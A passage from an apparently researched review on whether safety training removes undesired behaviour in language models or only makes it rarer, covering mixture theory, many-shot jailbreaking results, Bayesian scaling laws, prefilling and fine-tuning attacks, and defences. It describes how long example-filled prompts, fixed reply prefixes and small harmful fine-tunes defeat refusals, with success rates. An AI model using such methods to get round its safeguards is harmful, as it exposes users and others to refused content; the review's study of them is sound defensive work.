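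The theorem implies little about complete language models. It covers only one attention layer, and Bhargava and colleagues call the effect of many layers with other operations between them an open problem. It also concerns reaching an exact vector, whereas a user only needs the right token to get the highest score, and many vectors may achieve that. The exponential $e^c$ can be very large, and the threshold then excludes almost nothing. The threshold also grows with $k$, so every output passes the test if the prompt is allowed to be long enough.

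### Prefixes that turn a transformer into a lookup table

In a second paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision. This at first seems to contradict their earlier result. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the sequence length, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025).

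*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) gives a construction that helps explain how this is possible. Its prefix works like a lookup table in which each vector stores a possible input and the desired output for it. When a real input arrives, the attention layer gives most of its attention to the closest stored inputs and returns the average of their outputs. The prefix doesn't need to change how the text attends to itself, so the construction is compatible with the earlier limits.

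The table can be extremely long. Petrov and colleagues give bounds on the prefix length needed for a given precision, and a simple table of evenly spaced points shows why it can be so large. If the function changes at a limited rate, halving the error requires about half the spacing between points. This doubles the number of points with one input dimension, but multiplies it by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, with ten. Hsu and Lai similarly find that precision depends on the dimension of the data. Their prompts can be shorter if the numbers in each vector are larger or the network has a higher dimension.

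These proofs also rely on vectors that can hold any real numbers, so the counting limit does not apply to them. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer for which a single optimised vector can select any string of $N$ tokens. On LLaMA-7B, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs by varying one vector, whereas one ordinary token could produce at most 32,000. Chatbot users can send only tokens, so soft prompts matter mainly to people who can run the model themselves.

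Some universality results require a specially designed transformer instead of optimised vectors. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt works like a program that the transformer runs. The required prompt length depends partly on the transformer's design. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), changing one mathematical function in the first layer greatly reduces the number of tokens sufficient to approximate a continuous function.

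These results don't show that a model has learned the behaviour a prompt produces. Hsu and Lai's construction works even on a network with random weights. The prefix contains all the information about the desired function, much as a prompt for copying contains the text to copy. Universality therefore can't establish that safety training leaves an undesired behaviour in the model.

### Limits for prompts made of ordinary tokens

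Yu and colleagues study transformers with fixed weights and prompts made of ordinary tokens, the case closest to a user's situation. They prove that no transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers to certain questions, even if the prompt's length may grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. They note that this doesn't contradict the universality results, which use either optimised vectors or specially constructed transformers.

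They also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but no known method decides every case quickly. This difficulty applies to the worst case and offers little protection in ordinary ones. For example, Bhargava and colleagues' gradient-based search took about two minutes per case on a model with 7 billion weights.

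Two further theorems concern prompts that are very short or very long compared with the answer. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, the prompt's effect on the answer's average log-probability per token shrinks towards zero, because later tokens give a growing share of their attention to the answer itself.

A short prompt can have a large effect on a long reply even if the average change per token is small. In the earlier worked example with α at one in a million, a prompt can make a long bad reply at most a million times as likely. That raises the reply's natural-log probability by 13.8, which averages only 0.014 per token over 1,000 tokens. The prompt only has to get the bad reply started, because the reply's first bad sentences make more bad sentences likely.

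A very long prompt can leave the question with almost no effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, a prompt that makes a particular answer likely for one question makes it almost equally likely for any other question of the same length that ends with the same token. If 100 such questions need different answers, the geometric mean of the correct answers' probabilities with that prompt cannot be much more than 1%.

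A very long prompt might make a model repeat one undesired text and keep it from answering the user's particular request. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues allows prompts of any length but does not account for this effect. Yu and colleagues prove that every transformer has a prompt length at which the effect occurs, but that length depends on the weights, and their theorem does not establish whether a prompt that long would fit into the context window of any current model.

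## How many examples it takes to bring a behaviour back

In experiments, the prompts that brought back an undesired behaviour ranged from about three sentences, which made an open model voice disagreeable opinions, to more than 200 long examples, which made a commercial model answer requests that its developers had trained it to refuse.

### Three sentences on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using a badly behaved copy of the model to represent the ill-behaved component. They made the copy by fine-tuning the chat model on the undesired statements in a published collection, which covers more than 100 behaviours with 500 desired and 500 undesired statements for each. One desired statement for "agreeableness" is "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", and the copy learned to produce the opposite.

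The copy then wrote ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. After every sentence, the researchers drew 32 replies from the unmodified chat model and judged each reply by hand, based on its first sentence. They also measured the KL divergence between the copy's continuations and those of the chat model.

If the mixture account is right, this divergence should start near log(1/α), fall by about β with each sentence, and flatten near zero once $P_-$ dominates. The curve's starting height gives an estimate of α, and its slope an estimate of β. Wolf and colleagues put log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 across their Llama experiments. For agreeableness, log(1/α) divided by β came to 3, so the replies should have turned bad after about three sentences. All of them were still good after one sentence, and they turned bad at about the predicted length.

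The match between the predicted and observed lengths is weaker evidence for a mixture than it looks. Once the divergence reaches zero, the chat model writes the same text as the badly behaved copy, so its replies must be bad. Both measurements therefore reflect the same change, and neither tests whether a mixture produced it. The experiment does show that a few sentences were enough to bring the behaviour back, and that the researchers could write them without the true component.

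The results also depended on the separator between statements. With one separator, the chat model kept behaving well, so Wolf and colleagues could use it as the well-behaved component when estimating the values for agreeableness used earlier (β about 20, β′ about 30 and σ² about 50). In another experiment, with a different separator, the chat model switched to the bad behaviour after about three sentences.

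The case in which the prompt did not bring the behaviour back is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the copy were a true component of the chat model, with share α, its text could never supply more than log(1/α) units of evidence against the chat model as a whole. Ten sentences at 20 units each would supply 200 units, so α would have to be below 10<sup>−87</sup>. More likely, the copy was not a component of the chat model at all.

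The researchers estimated each divergence from the first eight tokens of a continuation. A whole sentence carries at least as much evidence on average, so the per-sentence estimates are probably too low. The behaviours they tested were also mild. The detailed results cover agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which only require the model to express an attitude. Developers probably train a chat model much harder against helping with a crime than against being disagreeable.

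For the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which has had no safety training, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value they fitted for the chat model. They conjectured that RLHF may make an undesired behaviour both rarer and easier to distinguish. Suppose log(1/α) is 24 and β is 8 after safety training, which gives the observed three sentences. If β had stayed at 1.6, the same α would have required 15 sentences. On these numbers, the rise in β would cancel four-fifths of the length that the lower α would otherwise require.

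The comparison is imperfect because the two models received prompts with different separators, and formatting alone had already made a large difference. The pretrained model's replies were also mostly bad or irrelevant to begin with, so the researchers had to count them differently. Wolf and colleagues present the idea as an open conjecture, and the evidence doesn't support anything stronger.

### Hundreds of examples on larger models

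In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested much longer prompts, each containing many examples of an assistant showing the undesired behaviour, followed by a new request. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered, as judged by an automated classifier that had agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

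| Examples in the prompt | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example. GPT-3's context window would have held six such examples, and at that length almost no prompts succeeded. Safety training was therefore adequate for the short prompts of a few years earlier, but not for the much longer prompts that later context windows allowed.

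Other behaviours needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its replies after about eight examples and in more than 90% after 256. On yes/no questions about psychopathic traits, about 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B alike to give the undesired answer almost every time. (Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens, but these questions are short.)

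Part of the team repeated the test with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The best other attack with published results for that model succeeded on 2%.

The effect did not always carry over between subjects. When all the examples came from the discrimination category, Claude 2.0 still refused requests for help with deception. This fits the weaker version of the theorem's premise, under which a prompt brings back text typical of one source but not necessarily a bad reply to every request.

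The Llama 2 numbers cannot apply to these harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues' range for a single sentence starts at 5 units of evidence. If each example supplied that much, 128 examples would supply 640, and a behaviour that took all 128 to bring back would have had a starting weight of about 10<sup>−278</sup>. Each example must have supplied far less evidence, at least by the time the prompt was long.

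### The power law

Success rates are uninformative while nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gives to a particular undesired reply, which can rise a great deal before the reply ever appears. Its average negative logarithm followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{undesired reply}\mid n\text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-b}+K$$

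$C$ sets the starting point of the curve, $b$ is the slope (how fast the reply becomes more likely), and $K$ is a floor that remains however many examples the prompt contains. (The paper uses α for $b$, but this α is unrelated to the starting weight.) If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. For example, a slope of 0.5 then means that four times as many examples halve the negative log-probability.

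A safeguard can change the starting point, $C$, or the slope, $b$, and the two have very different effects on the number of examples needed. Suppose the reply is a single word, $K$ is zero, and a user wants a 50% chance of getting that reply. The negative log-probability then has to fall to 0.69, which takes $(C/0.69)^{1/b}$ examples.

| Effect of training | C | b | Examples for an even chance | Tokens at 340 per example |
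|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 208 | 71,000 |
| Raises the starting point | 20 | 0.5 | 833 | 280,000 |
| Halves the slope | 10 | 0.25 | 43,300 | 15 million |
| Removes the slope | 10 | 0 | no number is enough | – |

Doubling $C$ makes the reply about 22,000 times rarer after one example, from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million. A test with short prompts would show an enormous improvement, but the user needs only four times as many examples to bring the behaviour back. Halving the slope instead doesn't change the reply's probability after one example, but it makes the required prompt about 200 times as long.

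### What fine-tuning did to the curve

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during ordinary safety training, using both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. In both cases the starting point rose and the slope did not fall. (The paper's text and plots show this rise, though one caption describes it as a decrease.) To check whether reinforcement learning had only changed how strongly the model prefers its most likely tokens, they adjusted the strength of that preference directly. This moved the starting point much less than the training had.

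They then trained against the attack itself. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, harmful or harmless, and the model was always trained to give a harmless reply. They tested it on prompts with up to 30 examples. Again the starting point rose and the slope stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten examples gave the same result in a smaller model of the Claude 2.0 family.

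After enough training on examples, harmless examples in a prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, because the model already gave such replies without them. Harmful examples still made a harmful reply more likely. This suggests that the training had changed the model's default reply but had not stopped it from following the pattern in its prompt.

Anil and colleagues conclude that more training of these kinds only lengthens the prompt the attack needs. They say this may be enough for a model with a limited context window, as in the second row of the table above, where the prompt grows from 71,000 to 280,000 tokens. But they caution that other attacks can be combined with the examples to lower the starting point again, which shortens the required prompt. They also leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

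The conclusion about all prompt lengths is an extrapolation, because the training against the attack covered ten examples and the tests covered 30, while the attack on harmful requests became effective at around 100. The conclusion also may not hold for other models, since *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that similar training did flatten the slope on Llama 3.1 8B.

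Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were easier to influence in this way, with steeper slopes on many tasks. In the worked example, raising the slope from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of examples from 208 to 86. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, a single slope fitted all sizes on two tests of ordinary ability, and only the starting point depended on size.

### Whether the power law fits the Bayesian explanation

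Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues found power laws on six ordinary question-answering tests, using the version of Claude 2.0 from before fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research, says this is apparently "a general property of in-context learning". This supports the premise, shared by Wolf and colleagues and earlier Bayesian work, that one mechanism selects both useful and harmful behaviour. It also means that weakening the mechanism in general would make the model worse at learning from examples.

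The curve fits the simplest Bayesian account poorly. If every example supplied the same evidence, each would raise the log-odds of the reply by the same amount. In the worked example with a starting point of 10 and a slope of 0.5, the log-odds rise by about 1.7 per example between the first and the fourth, but by only 0.005 per example, about 300 times less, between the 64th and the 256th.

The relaxed version of the theorem, in which evidence weakens as the prompt grows, can allow for part of this gradual decline. Averaging may also explain some of it, because even if each request switched abruptly at its own number of examples, the average over many requests would still fall gradually, much as it does with repeated sampling.

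The finding that training moves only the starting point roughly matches the theorem, in which a safeguard lowers α and changes nothing else. In the worked example, going from one example to four lowers the negative log-probability from 10 to 5. If training lowered α alone, the same three extra examples would still supply 5 units of evidence, and a model that started at 20 would fall to 15. Under a power law with an unchanged slope, it would fall to 10. The examples would then supply twice as much evidence as before, which is closer to Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that safety training also raises β.

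The data for longer replies can hardly distinguish these possibilities. The negative log-probability of a particular insult was around 100 units or more, mostly because there are so many ways to word one. Suppose that before training it falls from 120 to 100 as the number of examples increases over some range, and that after training it starts at 140. Over the same range, it would fall to 120 if only α had changed and to about 117 if the slope had stayed the same.

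Anil and colleagues also describe a mechanism in which evidence does not accumulate. In their simplified model of a transformer, one attention head computes a vector for each example and passes on the average. Adding examples makes the average less noisy but does not shift it systematically. The expected success rate then approaches a fixed limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

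That limit can be well below 100%, whereas the theorem requires the total evidence to grow without bound. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about very long prompts, although both predict that improvement slows down. The measured success rates do not show which account is right, because they were still rising at 205 examples. The researchers did not test whether real models work like their simplified model.

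A comparison of two defences adds to the evidence that a defence's position in the prompt matters. With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests. Placing 20 refusals before the examples reduced this to 54%, a change of −0.29 in log-odds. Placing warnings both before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%, a change of −4.3. The warnings also differed from the refusals in wording, so this comparison alone can't show that position caused the difference. However, Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between a refusal at the start of the prompt and one at the end.

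### Success that falls with length, and harmless text that weakens refusals

The attack's success rate rose smoothly on Claude 2.0, but not on every model. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. As the prompts grew, the success rate often rose, then fell, then rose again. Chen and colleagues' undefended Llama model was most vulnerable at 64 examples, not at the largest number.

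A fall is hard to explain if the examples are text from $P_-$. Individual sentences can lower the weight of $P_-$, but the average weight over such texts never falls as they get longer. Either the examples were not typical of any component the models contain, or something besides the choice between components was changing. The first is possible because Kim and colleagues took their examples from public collections, and developers may have trained the models to recognise and refuse such material.

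Extra examples can also hurt performance on harmless tasks, which suggests a more general difficulty with long prompts. In *AdapShot* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights answered 86.4% of questions correctly with about 60 examples but only 67.9% with 256. The method of choosing the examples also differed, so their number may not explain the whole gap. Still, difficulty with long prompts might make a model worse at following harmful patterns as well as useful ones.

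Kim and colleagues also found that long harmless text, even when meaningless, could weaken refusals about as much as harmful examples did. This is a more serious problem for the Bayesian explanation, because harmless text should be evidence for the well-behaved component or for neither component.

A mixture with more components could explain part of the result. Harmless questions with helpful answers are evidence for a component that answers every question, and that component might answer a harmful one too. Meaningless text isn't evidence for such a component, so in that case it is more plausible that length itself weakens the effect of safety training, perhaps because developers do most of that training on short conversations. In the rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips, the model's starting preference also fades as the text grows, whatever the text contains.

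These experiments are only partly comparable with those of Anil and colleagues. The experiments here measured success rates on 50 requests instead of log-probabilities, and the complete pattern of rise, fall and rise appeared only when the prompt also contained a malicious instruction. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt came close to the maximum length. The tests with harmless text also included a malicious instruction, so they show that harmless text made that instruction more effective, not that it produced harmful replies by itself.

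In the theorem, a longer prompt matters only because it can supply more evidence, so a filter that removed harmful examples would remove the danger. If length alone weakens refusals, that filter would leave some of the danger in place, and developers would also have to test refusals after long, ordinary conversations.

All these tests of prompt length used models from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers of examples cannot be carried over to 2026 models. Newer models may lose little of their ability when a safeguard fails. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, across 28 attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

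## Whether fine-tuning removes a behaviour or only makes it less likely

Fine-tuning could make an undesired behaviour rarer by lowering its starting weight, as in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. It could also make the model learn more slowly from examples in the prompt, or erase the knowledge that the behaviour depends on. A model changed in any of these ways may refuse every ordinary request. Telling them apart requires measuring how the probability of the undesired reply changes as the number of examples grows.

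The table applies the odds rule to a variant of the earlier worked example, with the same two sources and α set to one in a million. Each example supplies a tenth as much evidence as a bad sentence does, so it multiplies the odds by 1.57 instead of 90.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Examples until the two sources are equally likely | Examples needed to go from 10% to 90% weight | Highest rate of bad replies |
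|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 10 | 90% |
| Lowers α to one in a trillion | 61 | 10 | 90% |
| Halves the evidence per example | 61 | 20 | 90% |
| Erases part of the knowledge | 41 | 13 | 30% |
| Erases all of it | never | – | 1% |

Lowering α moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, slower learning stretches it, and erasure lowers its maximum. A test with ten examples can't distinguish the five cases, because it would find about 1% bad replies in all of them. Finding the point at which the behaviour returns isn't enough to distinguish them either, because that point is 61 examples for both a lower α and slower learning.

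### A law derived from Bayes' rule

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a formula that can be fitted to measured curves. It assumes that the model contains $M$ tasks, each with a starting weight $\rho_m$, and that the prompt consists of $n$ independent examples of one task, which are treated as identical. If task $m$ gives such an example the probability $p_m$, it gives the whole prompt the probability $p_m^n$. By Bayes' rule, the weight of task $m$ after the prompt is proportional to $\rho_m p_m^n$.

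The probability of another example of the same kind is the average of the $p_m$ under these new weights:

$$P(\text{next example}\mid n)=\frac{\sum_{m}\rho_m\,p_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_{m}\rho_m\,p_m^{\,n}}$$

For real prompts, Arora and colleagues add an efficiency coefficient, written κ here, which multiplies $n$. It allows for examples that supply more or less evidence than one ideal example would. With only two tasks, the law becomes

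$$P(\text{next example}\mid n)=\frac{\alpha\,p^{\,\kappa n+1}+(1-\alpha)\,q^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\alpha\,p^{\,\kappa n}+(1-\alpha)\,q^{\,\kappa n}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the task shown in the prompt assigns to its own examples, $q$ is the probability that the other task assigns to them, and α is the starting weight of the task shown. This formula is the odds rule again, with each example multiplying the odds by $(p/q)^{\kappa}$. The first table uses $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.1$.

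A safeguard that only makes the behaviour rarer lowers α, one that slows learning lowers κ, and one that erases the behaviour lowers $p$. But the evidence per example is $\kappa\ln(p/q)$, so a change in κ is hard to interpret without also knowing $p$ and $q$. If the curve is still rising where the data end, the estimate of $p$ is also partly a guess.

With five tasks, the full law has 30 parameters plus κ, because every task needs a probability for every other task's examples. Arora and colleagues reduce the total to 16, including κ, by assuming that each task gives the same probability to the examples of all the others. A power law for these tasks has 15 parameters.

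### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, which has five concepts. The models had up to 16 layers and 114 million weights, and all were trained with about the same amount of computation. Those with one or two layers showed no in-context learning. For the others, the researchers measured the typical error of each fitted curve as a fraction of the average probability. They also fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve and used it to predict the rest.

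| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Power law that levels off at both ends | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian law as described above | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian law with a different simplification | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |
| Full Bayesian law | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

All the laws fit the complete curves almost equally well, so the fits can't show that the models are Bayesian, and Arora and colleagues don't claim otherwise. One simplified version of the Bayesian law was better than the power law at predicting the rest of a curve from a short beginning. A version that merged different parameters was hardly better than the power law, and the full law was three times worse. The advantage also disappeared with slightly more data. When predicting from the first 10% of the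 curve, the average error across model sizes was 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law.

The fitted parameters support the Bayesian law more strongly. The training text contained all five concepts in equal shares, and the fitted starting weights were roughly equal, though noisy. The efficiency coefficient was higher when each example was longer, as expected if longer examples carry more evidence.

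On seven real models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average errors were again close, at 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve. Arora and colleagues argue that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better, and that the simplified attention head of Anil and colleagues therefore can't be the real mechanism. But the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, and most were not statistically significant.

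### Fine-tuning small models

Since the researchers had trained the small models themselves, they could see what fine-tuning did to each parameter. They fine-tuned the models on example texts from only one of the five concepts. After a certain amount of this training, the starting weight shifted abruptly to that concept. Larger models needed more training before this happened.

Enough training also lowered $p$ for the other four concepts. Even a prompt full of examples of a concept no longer made its text as likely as before, so the models had lost some of their knowledge of these concepts. Fine-tuning can therefore erase a behaviour, at least in a small model and with a great deal of training. The largest amount of fine-tuning used as much text as five passes through the original training data, which equals the 16-layer model's entire first training.

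The paper is inconsistent about how this loss of knowledge depends on model size. According to the text, knowledge declined after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size, but according to a caption, it declined more slowly in larger models. In a separate experiment where all models trained for the same number of steps, the small ones lost their knowledge much faster. Arora and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the small models' poor initial training. The evidence that larger models need more fine-tuning to shift the starting weight is firmer than the evidence that they keep their knowledge longer.

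The other experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The preferred texts came from one concept and the rejected texts from the other four. This training changed the models' knowledge more than fine-tuning on examples did, but it also lowered $p$ for the favoured concept, so it damaged knowledge it was meant to preserve.

The fitted parameters are less trustworthy after heavy fine-tuning. The Bayesian law's average error rose from 0.034 with the least fine-tuning on examples to 0.111 with the most, and the other laws did no better. Some of this increase may only reflect the error measure, which divides by an average probability that fine-tuning can reduce.

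### Llama 3.1 before and after fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version. They gave both versions long prompts with examples of three undesirable personas and of compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench. Instruct had lower starting weights for all four behaviours, but with enough examples each behaviour's fitted weight approached one in both versions. They conclude that fine-tuning lowered the probability of harmful behaviour without making it harder to learn from a prompt.

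The paper plots the starting weights but doesn't give their values. The other fitted parameters, which are listed in an appendix, are less consistent with this conclusion. Each persona test has two values of $p$, one for the trait and one for its opposite.

| Behaviour | κ, base | κ, Instruct | p, base | p, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
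| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

For the personas, κ was two to four times lower after fine-tuning, which suggests slower learning. But $p$ was higher, meaning Instruct adopted a persona more completely once it had seen enough examples, and this can offset the lower κ. For example, if $q$ for Machiavellianism were 0.40 in the base model and 0.35 in Instruct, each example would supply about 0.07 units of evidence in both. The paper doesn't list $q$, and κ alone isn't enough to tell whether learning slowed.

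For harmful requests, κ rose and $p$ fell by more than half. Taken at face value, the fall in $p$ means that fine-tuning partly erased the behaviour. This result is much less reliable than the persona results, because the typical error of the fit for Instruct was 19% of the average probability, compared with about 2% for the personas, and the base model performed worse in long prompts.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning lowered the starting weights and that a long prompt could still elicit the behaviours. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing else. If the fivefold difference in β that Wolf and colleagues report between a pretrained and a chat model is real, it would suggest faster learning after fine-tuning.

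The HarmBench test also measured compliance only indirectly. To avoid having to judge complete replies, Arora and colleagues recorded only the probability of the stock phrase that began every compliant example. A model could start with that phrase and then refuse, or comply without using it.

### How far into a reply the training reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. For 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the paper compared the next-token probabilities of fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of their base versions at each position in the answer. The KL divergence between the versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. These first tokens come after the prompt, whereas the starting weight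 α is the share of the undesired component before any prompt.

The first few words of a reply can determine whether the rest is harmful. The fine-tuned Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, although it had received no safety training. The fine-tuned model almost never answered these requests by itself, but when the researchers fixed the first five tokens of its reply to those of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and in 57.0% when they fixed the first 40.

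Qi and colleagues trace this pattern to the training data. People who write example replies don't begin with a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own replies. Soon nearly all its replies to harmful requests start with a refusal, so it is rarely trained on text that follows a harmful beginning.

Lowering α would produce the same pattern. If training reduced α from one half to one in a million in the original worked example, the first sentence of a reply consisting only of bad sentences would become 45 times less likely. Given the sentences before it, the second would become 88 times less likely, the third 52 times and the fourth 2.3 times. From the fifth sentence on, training would make almost no difference, because the earlier bad sentences would have acted as a prompt and made the ill-behaved source likely again.

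If training changes only α, the total reduction in any text's probability is also limited to a factor of α before training divided by α after it. In this example the limit is 500,000, or 13.1 natural-log units, however long the reply is. Training that keeps suppressing harmful text far into a reply must therefore have changed the components themselves.

Qi and colleagues tried to make fine-tuning affect later tokens in a response. They trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed in harmless conversations to preserve its other abilities. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the attacks they tested succeeded much less often.

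| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection was strongest against the kind of beginning used in the training examples and weaker against optimised text. None of the tests used long prompts full of examples, so they don't show how the deeper training would affect the curve that Arora and colleagues measured.

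The deeper training didn't remove the behaviour either, since further fine-tuning on harmful data could still bring it back. For the original chat model, 100 harmful examples and six small weight updates were enough to raise the success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. A model that had lost the knowledge needed for harmful replies could hardly have relearned it from so little data. The updates changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. When Qi and colleagues penalised such changes for the first five tokens, full fine-tuning on the same examples gave a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

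*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that introducing the training data in stages makes DPO suppress unsafe tokens much further into the reply. On 200 unsafe replies, the staged version's total suppression was about three times that of ordinary DPO, averaged over three models. At token positions 20 to 100, mean suppression per token was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO.

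If these figures are natural-log units, a lower α cannot explain them. Over 81 positions, 9.0 units per token add up to 729 units, so α would have to fall by a factor of about 10<sup>317</sup>. Even the 3.3 units per token of ordinary DPO would require a factor of about 10<sup>116</sup>. But the measurements cover particular replies, not the behaviour in general. DPO can make a specific text extremely unlikely while the same content in other words remains more probable, and in Arora and colleagues' small models it also reduced the probability of preferred text. Strong suppression of particular wordings therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

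Safety-trained models also appear to represent harmful content internally deep in a reply without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless replies using a model's internal state, and did so more easily the further the reply had progressed. The signal was clear mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the reply's own tokens. Ordinary training may therefore be weak partly because of when the model uses this information, rather than because the model lacks it.

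### Training against long prompts

Ordinary safety training contains few long prompts full of harmful examples. Anil and colleagues found that training on such prompts raised the starting point of the power law but did not change its slope. Ackerman and Panickssery, however, obtained a flatter slope on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained 8 to 65 examples of insults or harmful answers and ended with an acceptable reply. The rest were harmless.

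In tests with the longest prompts, which mostly contained 48 examples, the share of acceptable replies rose from 56–79% to 96–99% on three sets of harmful questions, two of which came from sources that the training had not used. On insults, it rose from 4% to 100%, according to one of the two automated judges. The slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.001, so adding examples no longer made an insult more likely.

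The model kept its general ability to learn from examples. It did as well as before at inferring, from up to 64 examples, how to relabel a string of zeros and ones. This is evidence that a developer can protect a model from harmful examples without weakening in-context learning as a whole. The model also refused fewer harmless requests.

Ackerman and Panickssery argue that their result differs from Anil and colleagues' partly because their own training set included a variety of attack formats. Without that variety, the protection did not extend beyond the formats used in training. Anil and colleagues also tested longer prompts than they had trained on, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the range of lengths used in training.

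A model may still be learning from the examples in a prompt even if its curve is flat over the first 48. In the first table of this section, lowering α to one in a trillion leaves the rate of bad replies at about 1.2% after 48 examples, while the original model has reached 90%. But each example still provides the same amount of evidence, and the switch comes at 61 examples. On one set of harmful questions, the slope remained negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that failures would begin at around 256 examples. That prompt would be about four times as long as the 8,192-token context window they used.

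On another set, the slope became positive, meaning that more harmful examples made a harmful reply less likely. This is harder to explain by a lower α. In terms of the mixture, the examples had become evidence for the well-behaved component, because training had taught the model that a refusal follows them. Such training changes what a particular kind of prompt is evidence for. It doesn't erase the harmful knowledge or slow learning in general, so a different kind of prompt might still work.

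### Knowledge that the model never learned

The clearest way to keep a model from having some knowledge is to leave that knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

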